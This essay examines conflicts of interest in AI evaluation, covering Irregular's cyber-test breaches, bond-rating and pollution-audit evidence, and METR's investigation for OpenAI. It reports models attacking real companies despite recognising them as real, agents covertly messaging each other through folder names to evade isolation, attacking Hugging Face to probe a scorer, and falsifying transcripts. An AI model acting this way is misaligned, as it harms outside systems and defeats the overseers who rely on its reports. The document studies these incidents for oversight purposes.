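Later in August Irregular published its post, which it said it had timed "to follow public comments from all relevant customers". But Google did not comment until September 18, after The Wall Street Journal's report, when it confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May. Irregular then acknowledged that the breaches at all four labs were part of the same issue and that it had told the labs in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing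 AI hacks*.

Google said it saw no need for a public announcement because the models had done no damage to the companies, according to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, which cites The Guardian. Google had made sure the three companies knew.

### Confidentiality or deference?

Irregular had an ordinary reason to keep quiet about Google, because security testers routinely promise their clients secrecy and few companies would hire one that didn't. Early publicity could also have attracted other attackers to the real website that shared a name with the fictional company, since the site lacked common protections. Irregular told OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic, and all four labs knew by the end of July. The Record criticised Irregular for not saying whether it had notified the breached organisations, but Irregular states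 in the post on its site that it had.

But confidentiality doesn't explain the phrase "all relevant customers". Readers in August would reasonably have concluded that three labs were the whole list. Further down, Irregular wrote, more accurately, that the timing had allowed "some of the relevant parties" to complete their disclosures. Perhaps Irregular did not count Google as relevant because Google planned no announcement, but readers could not have known that.

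If Irregular had said that one more customer had yet to comment, reporters would soon have guessed which one, since there are few frontier labs and Irregular listed Google on its website. Unlike a testing firm with hundreds of clients, one with a handful often can't publish a count without identifying someone.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had a similar failure at about the same time. It had deliberately given models internet access during a cyber test, and some of them acted outside the permitted network. Its own monitoring detected the activity on July 28. The institute published the names of the models, the number of incidents and the times it detected them, and promised an independent review. It does not depend on the labs for income, which may have made this openness easier.

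The institute's failure also suggests that tests can go wrong without commercial pressure. But short deadlines may have contributed to Irregular's mistake. Lahav later blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*.

Irregular also had its own reputation to protect, and disclosing a fourth lab's involvement would have made its mistake look worse. Its silence is therefore only weak evidence that it was deferring to Google. Whatever Irregular's motive, Google decided whether the public would learn that Gemini had broken into three companies, and the public learned it only because a newspaper found out.

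### How the labs assigned blame

Anthropic was the most willing to accept blame. In July it wrote that both companies could have checked the internet connection and reviewed the records more thoroughly, and that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It then considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in Claude.

By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and concluded that its Claude models had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet, and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task. In a simulated exercise with a similar misconfiguration, Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic has asked METR to investigate the incidents independently.

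OpenAI attributed its incident to the misconfiguration, thanked Irregular and promised to review its own arrangements for outside testing. CTech noted that OpenAI did not hold Irregular responsible. Meta gave few details, according to The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*.

Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, emphasised that "in all three of these instances, the model stopped", but Gemini had already gained access by then.

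Irregular accepted part of the blame but also pointed to the way its customers' software was set up, according to Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation*. In an August post, Irregular argued that the real website was so poorly protected that the incident revealed nothing particularly notable about the abilities or behaviour of any of the models.

That may be true of their abilities, but it is doubtful for their behaviour. Anthropic had already reported that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, recognised in all four that the company was real, and carried on. Google says that Gemini stopped when it realised the same thing. A lab's customers would want a tester to point out that difference, but Anthropic was harsher about its model than the firm it had hired to test it.

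### What became of the contracts

Irregular does not seem to have lost any of the labs as customers. Nevo told Globes in September that the company had kept all its clients and that its relationships with them had grown stronger (*Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm*). He spoke before Google's confirmation, but Google had known about the incidents for weeks. He has an obvious interest in saying this, and neither he nor the labs gave the value of any contract.

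There is firmer evidence that OpenAI continued to use Irregular. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company worked with OpenAI to test Astra's hacking abilities. Anthropic paused all outside cyber tests of unreleased models, then resumed them by the end of August under new conditions. Test networks must have no internet access by default, and testers must confirm this before every evaluation. Testers must also tell the model which systems it may attack and monitor its actions.

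These conditions apply to every organisation that tests unreleased Claude models with reduced cyber safeguards. They are sensible, but they give a lab more say in how its testers work, and a firm with 50 employees can meet them more easily than one with five.

Investors were not put off either. By late September, Irregular was raising money at a $1.5 billion valuation, more than three times the previous year's, with Thrive Capital and Greenoaks Capital leading the round. Globes reported that the deal was not final.

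The labs had several reasons to stay with Irregular. Few firms can build realistic hacking tests, the labs had models to release, and Anthropic accepted that it shared the blame. Irregular's mistake embarrassed the labs, but the firm had left them to describe their own incidents. They might react differently to a tester that published an unwelcome finding about a model.

### What losing one customer costs

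Irregular doesn't publish how much each lab pays it, so an invented firm, Brackley, illustrates the danger here. Brackley earns $10 million a year testing models for four labs, which contribute 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of its revenue.

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each customer's share of revenue and adding up the results. For Brackley, this gives 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. For a firm with *n* equal customers, the sum is *n* × (1/*n*)², or 1/*n*, so Brackley's revenue is about as concentrated as if it had 1/0.30, or 3.3, equal customers.

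The number of customers alone can be misleading. If a firm has five customers, one paying 80% of its revenue and the others 5% each, the sum of its squared revenue shares is 0.65, equivalent to about 1.5 equal customers. The firm therefore depends on its largest customer far more than Brackley does.

The danger also depends on how quickly a firm can cut its costs. Brackley spends $7 million a year on staff and test networks, whatever its revenue, and another 20 cents on computing for every dollar it earns. With all four customers, it spends $9 million and makes a $1 million profit.

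If the smallest lab leaves, Brackley's revenue falls to $9 million and its costs fall to $8.8 million, so it still makes $200,000 a year. If the largest leaves, revenue falls to $6 million but costs fall only to $8.2 million, so Brackley loses $2.2 million a year. To break even, it would have to cut its fixed costs by almost a third, probably by laying off some of the people who could help it win a new customer.

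Brackley needs $8.75 million in revenue to break even, so losing any one of its three larger customers could push it into a loss. Its managers would know this when deciding how to word a critical report, even if no lab ever threatened them.

The figure of 3.3 also doesn't account for the chance that customers would leave together. If Brackley made a mistake like Irregular's, all four labs would hear of it in the same week and might all leave for the same reason. Brackley would be safer with four customers in different industries, even if their shares were the same.

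Irregular has more protection than Brackley. At a generous $400,000 a year for each of its 50 employees, its staff would cost $20 million a year, so the $80 million it raised in 2025 would cover four years of staff costs, though not computing. It could probably have survived losing Google. But a company that wants to triple its valuation needs to keep growing, and losing a frontier lab as a customer would make that growth much harder to promise.

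### Four labs, one set of faults

Sharing a supplier creates a similar problem for the labs. Suppose each testing firm has a 5% chance of a serious hidden fault in any year. If four labs hire four unconnected firms, there is about a 19% chance that at least one lab is affected, but only a one in 160,000 chance that all four are. If they all hire the same firm, there is a 5% chance that all four are affected and a 95% chance that none are. A shared supplier makes it much more likely that all four labs are affected at once, though the average number of affected labs is the same.

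Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that four labs independently losing control of their models would be evidence about the models, whereas the summer's incidents came from one misconfigured test environment, which is a problem of managing suppliers. This is a fair correction to the impression left by four separate announcements, but it doesn't rule out a problem with the models, given what Anthropic later found about Claude.

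A shared fault can also make test results wrong without a security breach. If a mistake made one of Irregular's scenarios impossible to complete, every lab's model would fail it. Readers of four system cards might take the matching results as confirmation that none of the models was dangerous, when all four results came from the same broken test.

Still, sharing a supplier has advantages. When Anthropic found its incidents, Irregular could warn the other labs within days, whereas four separate firms might never have shared their findings. Labs that use the same tests can also compare their models more directly. And a firm with four large customers can afford more checks than a firm with one, although Irregular's checks missed this fault for about six months.

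Labs could keep these advantages and reduce the danger by having a second firm repeat the most important tests on its own network. They also need better records of the tests they buy. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes letting customers find out, months later, whether their tests ran on a faulty configuration. Anthropic could search its own transcripts and eventually scanned about 481 million of them for similar incidents, but a bank that hires a red-teaming firm to test its chatbot may have only the final report.

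## Does an examiner paid by the examined report less?

Irregular let its customers decide when the public would hear about their models' break-ins, but we can't tell from one firm's silence whether the customers' payments were the reason. Nobody appears to have run an experiment on AI testing firms, but economists have studied other industries in which the examined pay their examiners. Two cases are especially useful. In 1974 a credit-rating agency changed who paid it, and in 2009 researchers in India changed who paid pollution auditors for a random half of the factories in a study.

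### S&P's switch in 1974

A bond rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Companies with better ratings pay less interest, so companies want high ratings, while investors want accurate ones. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its ratings until July 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same switch four years earlier.

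*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the ratings that S&P and Moody's gave to the same corporate bonds between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's until S&P began charging bond issuers in 1974, then rose until there was no difference. Comparing the same bonds rules out many other explanations. If companies had simply become safer in 1974, for example, both agencies should have raised their ratings.

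The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, equivalent to S&P raising one bond in five by a full category. It cut the issuer's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved $51,000 a year in 1974, or over $222,000 in 2010 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, as one would expect if the fees influenced the ratings.

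But higher ratings can be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after agencies began to charge issuers, they became better and faster at predicting defaults, relative to agencies that charged investors. This suggests S&P may have been too harsh before 1974. The agencies may have improved because companies give the agencies they hire information that they don't give investors. Similarly, a lab may let a tester under contract examine an unreleased model while everyone else waits for the public version. A paid tester may therefore know more than an unpaid one but be more reluctant to publish all of it.

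Other sources of money can also create bias. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises a study in which participants' ratings leaned towards the position of the investor who was their client. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. By the same logic, an evaluator that depends on donations from people who fear AI might lean towards alarming results.

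An examiner's owners can influence its reports, as its customers can. Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together owned about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, found that Moody's rated the bonds of companies in which these two shareholders had important investments more favourably than S&P did. The gap was wider when the investment was larger or they had held it longer. The closest parallel in AI is Menlo Ventures, which has invested in both Goodfire and Anthropic.

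### What happened when Fitch grew

The credit rating industry's experience is discouraging for the idea that more competition corrects lenient examiners. In the median industry, Fitch, which competes with S&P and Moody's, issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011) used this variation in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* to compare how S&P and Moody's behaved where they faced more or less competition.

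Ratings from the two older agencies rose where Fitch had gained more of the market. They also became less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded, and worse at predicting defaults. In one version of the default test, which used only S&P's ratings, companies rated speculative grade (the riskier group) were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those rated investment grade when Fitch's share was low. When its share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

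Fitch didn't enter industries at random, so something else about those industries might explain the change. Becker and Milbourn found that Fitch's growth was not related to an industry's profits or its demand for debt. Figures from company accounts predicted defaults just as well where Fitch was strong, so these industries were probably not harder to judge. But these checks are weaker evidence than a real experiment would be. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of government bonds, found that S&P's and Moody's ratings rose after Fitch gained market share but fell after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. It also found that pressure from regulators weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

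Becker and Milbourn suggest two explanations. Agencies may protect their reputations for the sake of future profits, so competition that reduces those profits also weakens their reason to be honest. Or issuers may shop for the agency that gives them the best rating. S&P and Moody's still rated almost every corporate bond that Fitch did, so a company usually added Fitch without dropping the others. A lab can drop a tester, so shopping could be a bigger problem in AI.

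### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state regulator. Before the experiment, a factory could pick its auditor and negotiate the price. Factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480), well below what proper measurements would have cost at most of them. Some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

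Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 factories, mostly textile plants, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 under the old system and changed four things for the other 233:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
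- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat visits.

The researchers also had the colleges take independent measurements at some factories under the old system. The auditors reported that 7% of these factories were over the legal limit for particles in the air, but the colleges found that 59% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where a factory would look legal without looking suspiciously clean.

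Across all pollutants, the colleges found about 56% of readings within the limits, while the auditors reported about 85%. This gap of 29 percentage points shrank to about five under the new system. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one, so the change didn't come only from better auditors joining the experiment.

Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than under the old system, about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Most of the improvement came from water pollution and from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. A few factories under the old system had extremely high readings, and when the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction fell to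 between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests that this pay had its own effect, but the researchers did not assign it at random. They also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. If a central fund had paid the auditors but factories could still choose them, lenient auditors would still have got more work. So the Gujarat results don't show that a pooled fund for AI evaluations would be enough if labs kept choosing their testers.

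### Little evidence from AI firms

AI has nothing comparable to the Gujarat experiment. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* is still the broadest count of who tests the labs' models. It found that 68% of the evaluations in system cards were internal, which leaves about 166 by outsiders, or roughly two per card. The same outside organisations appear in several labs' cards, and some of them receive funding from the developers whose models they help evaluate.

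These numbers can't show whether the paid evaluators were more lenient. The count includes only what labs, evaluators and funders chose to disclose, and it covers who ran and funded each test, not whether anyone left out a result. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely reveals whether an evaluator softened or withheld a negative finding. Contracts would help answer the question, but they are mostly secret. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) bases its judgments of evaluators' independence on outward signs because the contract terms were not available.

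A good test would copy the S&P study by having two firms run the same evaluation on the same model, one paid by the lab and the other by a foundation, and repeating this for dozens of models. At present each firm mostly uses its own tests, so if a firm paid by the lab reports fewer problems than one that isn't, its test may just be easier. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, note that such questions are hard to study because nobody can observe what would have happened under other arrangements. They instead simulated a market of labs, evaluators, customers and regulators, but used it to study whether evaluators should keep their test questions secret, and left payment out.

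Labs can also shape the results by choosing what to test. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that frontier developers largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing and what becomes public. Even an honest firm that a lab hires to test for biological weapons will not report on the lab's electricity use. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 of developers' own release reports and 248 outside sources on subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental costs. It found the developers' reporting sparse, often superficial and, in some areas, declining, gaps that could arise without any evaluator suppressing findings.

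### When silence pays

A simple model shows when a testing firm would profit from keeping a finding quiet. Let *p* be the added risk of losing a contract if the firm publishes, *V* the future profit from that contract, and *G* what the firm gains from being candid, including any trouble it avoids. A firm that cares only about money stays quiet when

*p* × *V* > *G*

Larkfield, the invented firm that gets 60% of its revenue from one lab, makes a profit of $1 million a year. Over ten years, about $6 million of its $10 million profit would come from the lab, ignoring interest and the cost of layoffs. Suppose Larkfield discovers that the lab's new model gives more help with growing a dangerous virus than the lab believed. Larkfield thinks that publishing this would raise the risk of losing the contract during those ten years from 10% to 35%. Publishing would then have an expected loss of $1.5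 million, which is the added 25% risk multiplied by $6 million.

If there is a 5% chance that the public will learn what Larkfield knew, and every customer would then leave, staying quiet also has an expected cost of 5% of $10 million, or $500,000. Larkfield's only gain from publishing in this example is avoiding that cost, so it would make more money by staying quiet even if publishing added only nine percentage points of risk.

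The table shows what happens to the two costs when one thing changes at a time.

| Larkfield's situation | Expected cost of publishing | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lab provides 60% of its profit | $1.5 million | $0.5 million | Silence |
| Twenty equal customers | $0.125 million | $0.5 million | Publishing |
| A second firm repeats one test in five | $1.5 million | $2 million | Publishing |
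| Victims can sue Larkfield | $1.5 million | $0.8 million | Silence |

With twenty equal customers, each contract is worth $500,000, so a 25-point risk of losing one costs $125,000 if the other nineteen don't mind. If those nineteen were all labs that disliked bad publicity, and each became 5 points more likely to leave, publishing would cost $600,000 and silence would again be cheaper.

Repeat testing makes it riskier for a tester to stay silent about a fault. If a second firm repeats a fifth of Larkfield's tests and would find the same fault four times out of five, the chance that Larkfield's silence is exposed rises from 5% to about 20%. Repeat testing may also make the lab less likely to punish Larkfield for reporting a fault, since the lab would gain little from replacing Larkfield if the next tester might publish the same result.

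Liability deters silence less when a tester is worth less than the damages it could owe. Suppose staying silent gives Larkfield a 3% chance of a $50 million court judgment. The expected damages are $1.5 million, but Larkfield's owners can't lose more than the $10 million the company is worth to them, so the threat adds only $300,000 to the expected cost of silence. If the law required testers to carry insurance, the insurer would have to pay the rest and would have a strong reason to check Larkfield's reports.

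A reputation for candor can also attract new customers. If a candid report won Larkfield business from banks and hospitals that brought in more than $1 million in profit, publishing would be the better choice even with the lab's 60% share. But those customers would have to notice that the report was candid. Competition makes this harder to predict. If cheaper rivals halved all of Larkfield's profits, the comparison wouldn't change, because both sides would halve. But the rivals would also make Larkfield easier to replace, which would raise the added risk of publishing.

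A firm can also report less without hiding a result outright. It can describe a failure in three runs out of 100 as rare, put the result in an appendix, or stop after 20 attempts when the 21st might have succeeded. Each is harder to expose than a missing result, so the firm risks less.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A rating agency covers tens of thousands of securities, so losing one company's business would hardly affect it. Even so, S&P's ratings rose where the fees were larger. Testing firms often depend on a few labs, so they are probably under more pressure than S&P was.

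AI testing also lacks a settled standard. In Gujarat, the limit for particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and the colleges could measure them again. A credit rating is eventually tested when the borrower repays or defaults, though this can take years. Nobody has agreed how much help with a virus is too much for a model to give, or how many attempts a tester must make before calling a model safe. Two honest firms could reach different conclusions, and a biased one could defend an easy test as a reasonable choice. Leniency is therefore easier to hide in AI testing than in pollution audits, and rechecks would be less decisive.

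AI evaluations are easier for outsiders to check than Gujarat's factory audits. Gujarat's audit reports went to the factory and the regulator, whereas anyone can read a system card, and outside researchers can test a model after its release. If a paid tester had missed an obvious flaw, someone might find it within days. But the lab writes the card, and researchers can't test an unreleased version that the lab has since changed. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that evaluation reports state who the auditor was, what access it had and how others reviewed its work, which would at least help readers see which parts of a report to doubt.

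It also matters whether a finding is bad news for the lab. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers have used somewhat frightening results about their models' abilities to their own advantage, whereas a factory never benefits from a report that it pollutes too much. A lab can advertise with a test showing that its model is very good at hacking, but could not do so nearly as easily with a test showing that the model's safeguards fail or that it deceived its developers. Paid examiners are therefore more likely to soften findings about safeguards and the lab's conduct than findings about how capable the model is.

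Honest reports also have little effect unless someone acts on them. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories at least once, so the dirtiest ones had reason to worry when their audits became accurate. Labs face weaker penalties for a bad evaluation, so they are less likely to improve in response, but they also have less reason to punish the evaluator.

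Many of the people who run AI evaluators entered the field because they think advanced AI could be catastrophic, and some have turned down the labs' money. The auditors in Gujarat had no comparable cause, and this may be the biggest difference between the two groups. Someone who fears a catastrophe may well publish a finding that costs the firm $1.5 million, and colleagues who share that fear would probably object if the firm suppressed it. But a testing firm that takes venture capital also has investors, who may not share its founders' convictions.

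An evaluator's convictions can also lead it to report less. The essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argues that evaluators have accepted the labs' terms, under which development continues until an outsider proves that a particular system is dangerous. An evaluator that believes its access could help prevent a disaster may value a contract for far more than its profit. It could sincerely decide to soften one report to keep its access for when a more dangerous model arrives.

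## METR: an evaluator that takes no lab money but needs lab access

METR, the nonprofit that investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, has never accepted funding from an AI company. No lab can threaten its income, so it isn't under the pressure that the invented firms Larkfield and Brackley faced. But METR needs a lab's consent to study an unreleased model, read internal records or interview staff, and the lab usually reviews what METR writes before it is published.

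### Donors and their ties

Most of METR's income comes from donations. The supporters it names include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. A small part comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI.

METR does not accept donations from employees of frontier labs or from anyone donating at their direction. It used to be less strict. In an earlier post, its founder, Beth Barnes, said METR was open to donations from individual lab employees if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding (Barnes). METR's current summary of the rule doesn't mention investors in the labs or former employees who still own shares.

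METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. In August 2026 it announced that donors had committed about $71 million over the previous six months, CNBC reported. The figures aren't directly comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years, but METR has far more money than it did in 2024.

This money can create conflicts too. The UK's AI Security Institute is both a donor and a partner, so METR would be an awkward choice to review the institute's own testing failure. Donors who fear AI may prefer alarming results, but METR publishes reassuring ones too. In November 2025 it concluded that, if trends held, further development of models like OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would pose a low risk in the areas it had studied.

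### From informal pilots to an investigation

METR's first tests of frontier models, on GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023, led some people to think it was an auditor. METR was then a team called ARC Evals inside the Alignment Research Center. It later clarified that it had not audited either model. It had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, with no right or duty to tell anyone outside the labs what it found, and nobody had formally agreed that its results would affect a release. OpenAI had not let the team fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on particular tasks) or test the final version.

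By 2026 METR had much more access and could publish more of what it found. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Later a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*.

The Hugging Face inquiry was more urgent. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days between July 29 and August 16, 2026. They describe the work in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited them back twice, first to clear up questions about its data and then after they noted that the data was incomplete.

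OpenAI's agents had been working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must use one particular flaw to break into software and retrieve a flag, as in Irregular's exercises. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the assigned flaw. Agents with impossible tasks began to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but they noticed they could leave messages in folder names on a shared server. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

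Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. They did not submit them because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have cheated by submitting the flags. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

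METR also found that agents had tampered with about 7% of the transcripts it examined, making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. All the cases it found were small tests.

### What METR could not check

OpenAI chose the dates that METR would examine, June 26 to July 13. This period excluded the unauthorised message boards that agents had used in training since May and their continued attack on OpenAI's own systems after July 13. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, which did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work.

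METR couldn't run the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated it after the attack and said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

The roughly 1,300 transcripts were each very long, so METR had agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them. Those agents made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time, and they sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found no sign that Sol had lied in its analysis but couldn't rule it out.

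METR could describe the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI, citing its intellectual property, allowed 30 verbatim quotations in the public version, and METR paraphrased others. METR states at the top of the public version that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this because they can't see the original.

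### What free tokens are worth

METR uses free tokens from the labs for its evaluations, research and engineering, and Barnes listed free model access among METR's conflicting incentives. In the Hugging Face inquiry, METR used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's credits in six days. METR could have paid for this gift itself, since it was only a little over half a percent of the $71 million METR had just raised.

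OpenAI's permission was harder to replace. OpenAI at first limited METR to processing 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the limit to 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third. If the average transcript was 5 million tokens long, reading all 1,300 once would take about 2 hours and 40 minutes at the first limit and 16 minutes at the last. The limit therefore determines how many questions a researcher can investigate on a two-day visit.

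OpenAI also switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking-related requests, which had been obstructing METR's analysis. METR called this crucial to its work. An ordinary customer with $400,000 to spend would have received neither concession.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the inquiry. He wrote that OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR. It did not tell him what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak said that "talking to METR was my job", and believes he was actually fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

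Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denied sharing any, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In an open letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three fired researchers said Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

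OpenAI replied on October 9 that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the breach of trust went beyond what they had described in their letter and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*). OpenAI's statement did not identify the information or who received it. The first press reports did not identify them either, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

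The public evidence can't settle the dispute. Both accounts may be partly true, since Balesni could have thought a document was safe to share after he removed some details, while OpenAI still considered it confidential. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz says most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but he attributes this to OpenAI's track record, which isn't evidence about these three people.

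Labs have good reason to control what their staff send to evaluators. METR sorts the secrets it holds into six levels, the strictest of which limits information to a few people inside METR (METR (2026)). Even so, METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its systems. It believes they did not reach sensitive information.

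Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. So far it hasn't. On October 22 METR published the results of the attack exercise on OpenAI's monitoring, and in November OpenAI named METR one of its four embedded assessors.

The dismissals could still harm METR in a way that is harder to detect, because frightened employees may answer its questions truthfully but stop mentioning files it didn't know to ask for. During the Hugging Face inquiry, METR's researchers spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, whom they praised for being forthcoming. Balesni has since written that his former colleagues worry that someone will search their personal phones for messages to outside groups, CNBC reported.

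### Terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has promised embedded evaluators access comparable to an employee's. They could observe training, speak with staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. By October Anthropic was discussing pilots with METR and other nonprofits, which would use their own funding. METR has since published an assessment of how much AI sped up AI research at Anthropic in October.

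OpenAI's terms for METR, announced in November, refer to "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements" without defining them, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October.

In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR proposes studying a lab's internal incidents and whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse behaviour. As with Goodfire's probes, a model that stops misbehaving during training may only have learned to hide it. Someone who tests only the finished model can't tell which happened, and may not know there was ever a problem. METR therefore asked for the same access as an employee studying these questions, including to training code.

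Anthropic's terms look more generous, but they are a general promise being compared with the detailed terms of a particular agreement. METR's work on Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, is a better guide to Anthropic's practice. METR tested the model before release, without pay. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide. The summary covers whether Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, but not whether the model behaves as Anthropic intends.

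OpenAI gave METR more than a thousand unredacted transcripts in August, more than its vague November wording would guarantee. A contract listing the records and people METR could reach would probably protect it better, but OpenAI can hardly list the records of future incidents.

### Can the hope of access soften a report?

METR admitted in a footnote to the Hugging Face report that its work relies on strong relationships with companies. It had worried that the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and this worry affected its judgment calls while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. METR stands by its substantive claims and conclusions.

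METR had made similar choices in a pilot that covered several companies. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety, though these would have been useful to a regulator or to a bank choosing a supplier. According to a reader's comment under the report, METR acknowledged in a footnote that a company could leave the process silently at any time, and it had set a "relatively high bar" for objecting to redactions.

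An evaluator can soften a report for the public's benefit. Suppose METR expects that a blunt sentence about a lab's carelessness would make the lab 10 percentage points less likely to invite investigators after each of its next three serious incidents. If METR included the sentence, the public would lose 0.3 investigations on average, so METR might reasonably leave it out. But the same reasoning would apply to every later report, so METR would keep its access and each report would be a little milder than the evidence.

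METR's admission at least gives readers reason not to rely too heavily on the report's tone, though it doesn't identify the sentences METR changed. A paid evaluator has the same reasons to protect its access and also a financial one, but METR is unusually candid about this pressure in its footnote.

### After METR criticised a lab

METR has criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic without losing access to either. In April 2025 it said it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, and OpenAI disputed the suggestion that it was compromising on safety (TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*). METR still evaluated GPT-5 before its release that August. For GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it could study records of each model's reasoning and information from OpenAI about how it had trained the model.

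METR was harsher about Anthropic. In May 2026 it reviewed the section of an Anthropic risk report on AI automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions, among other problems. Anthropic still let METR test Opus 5.5 in September. In November METR published a review of the same section of Anthropic's next risk report.

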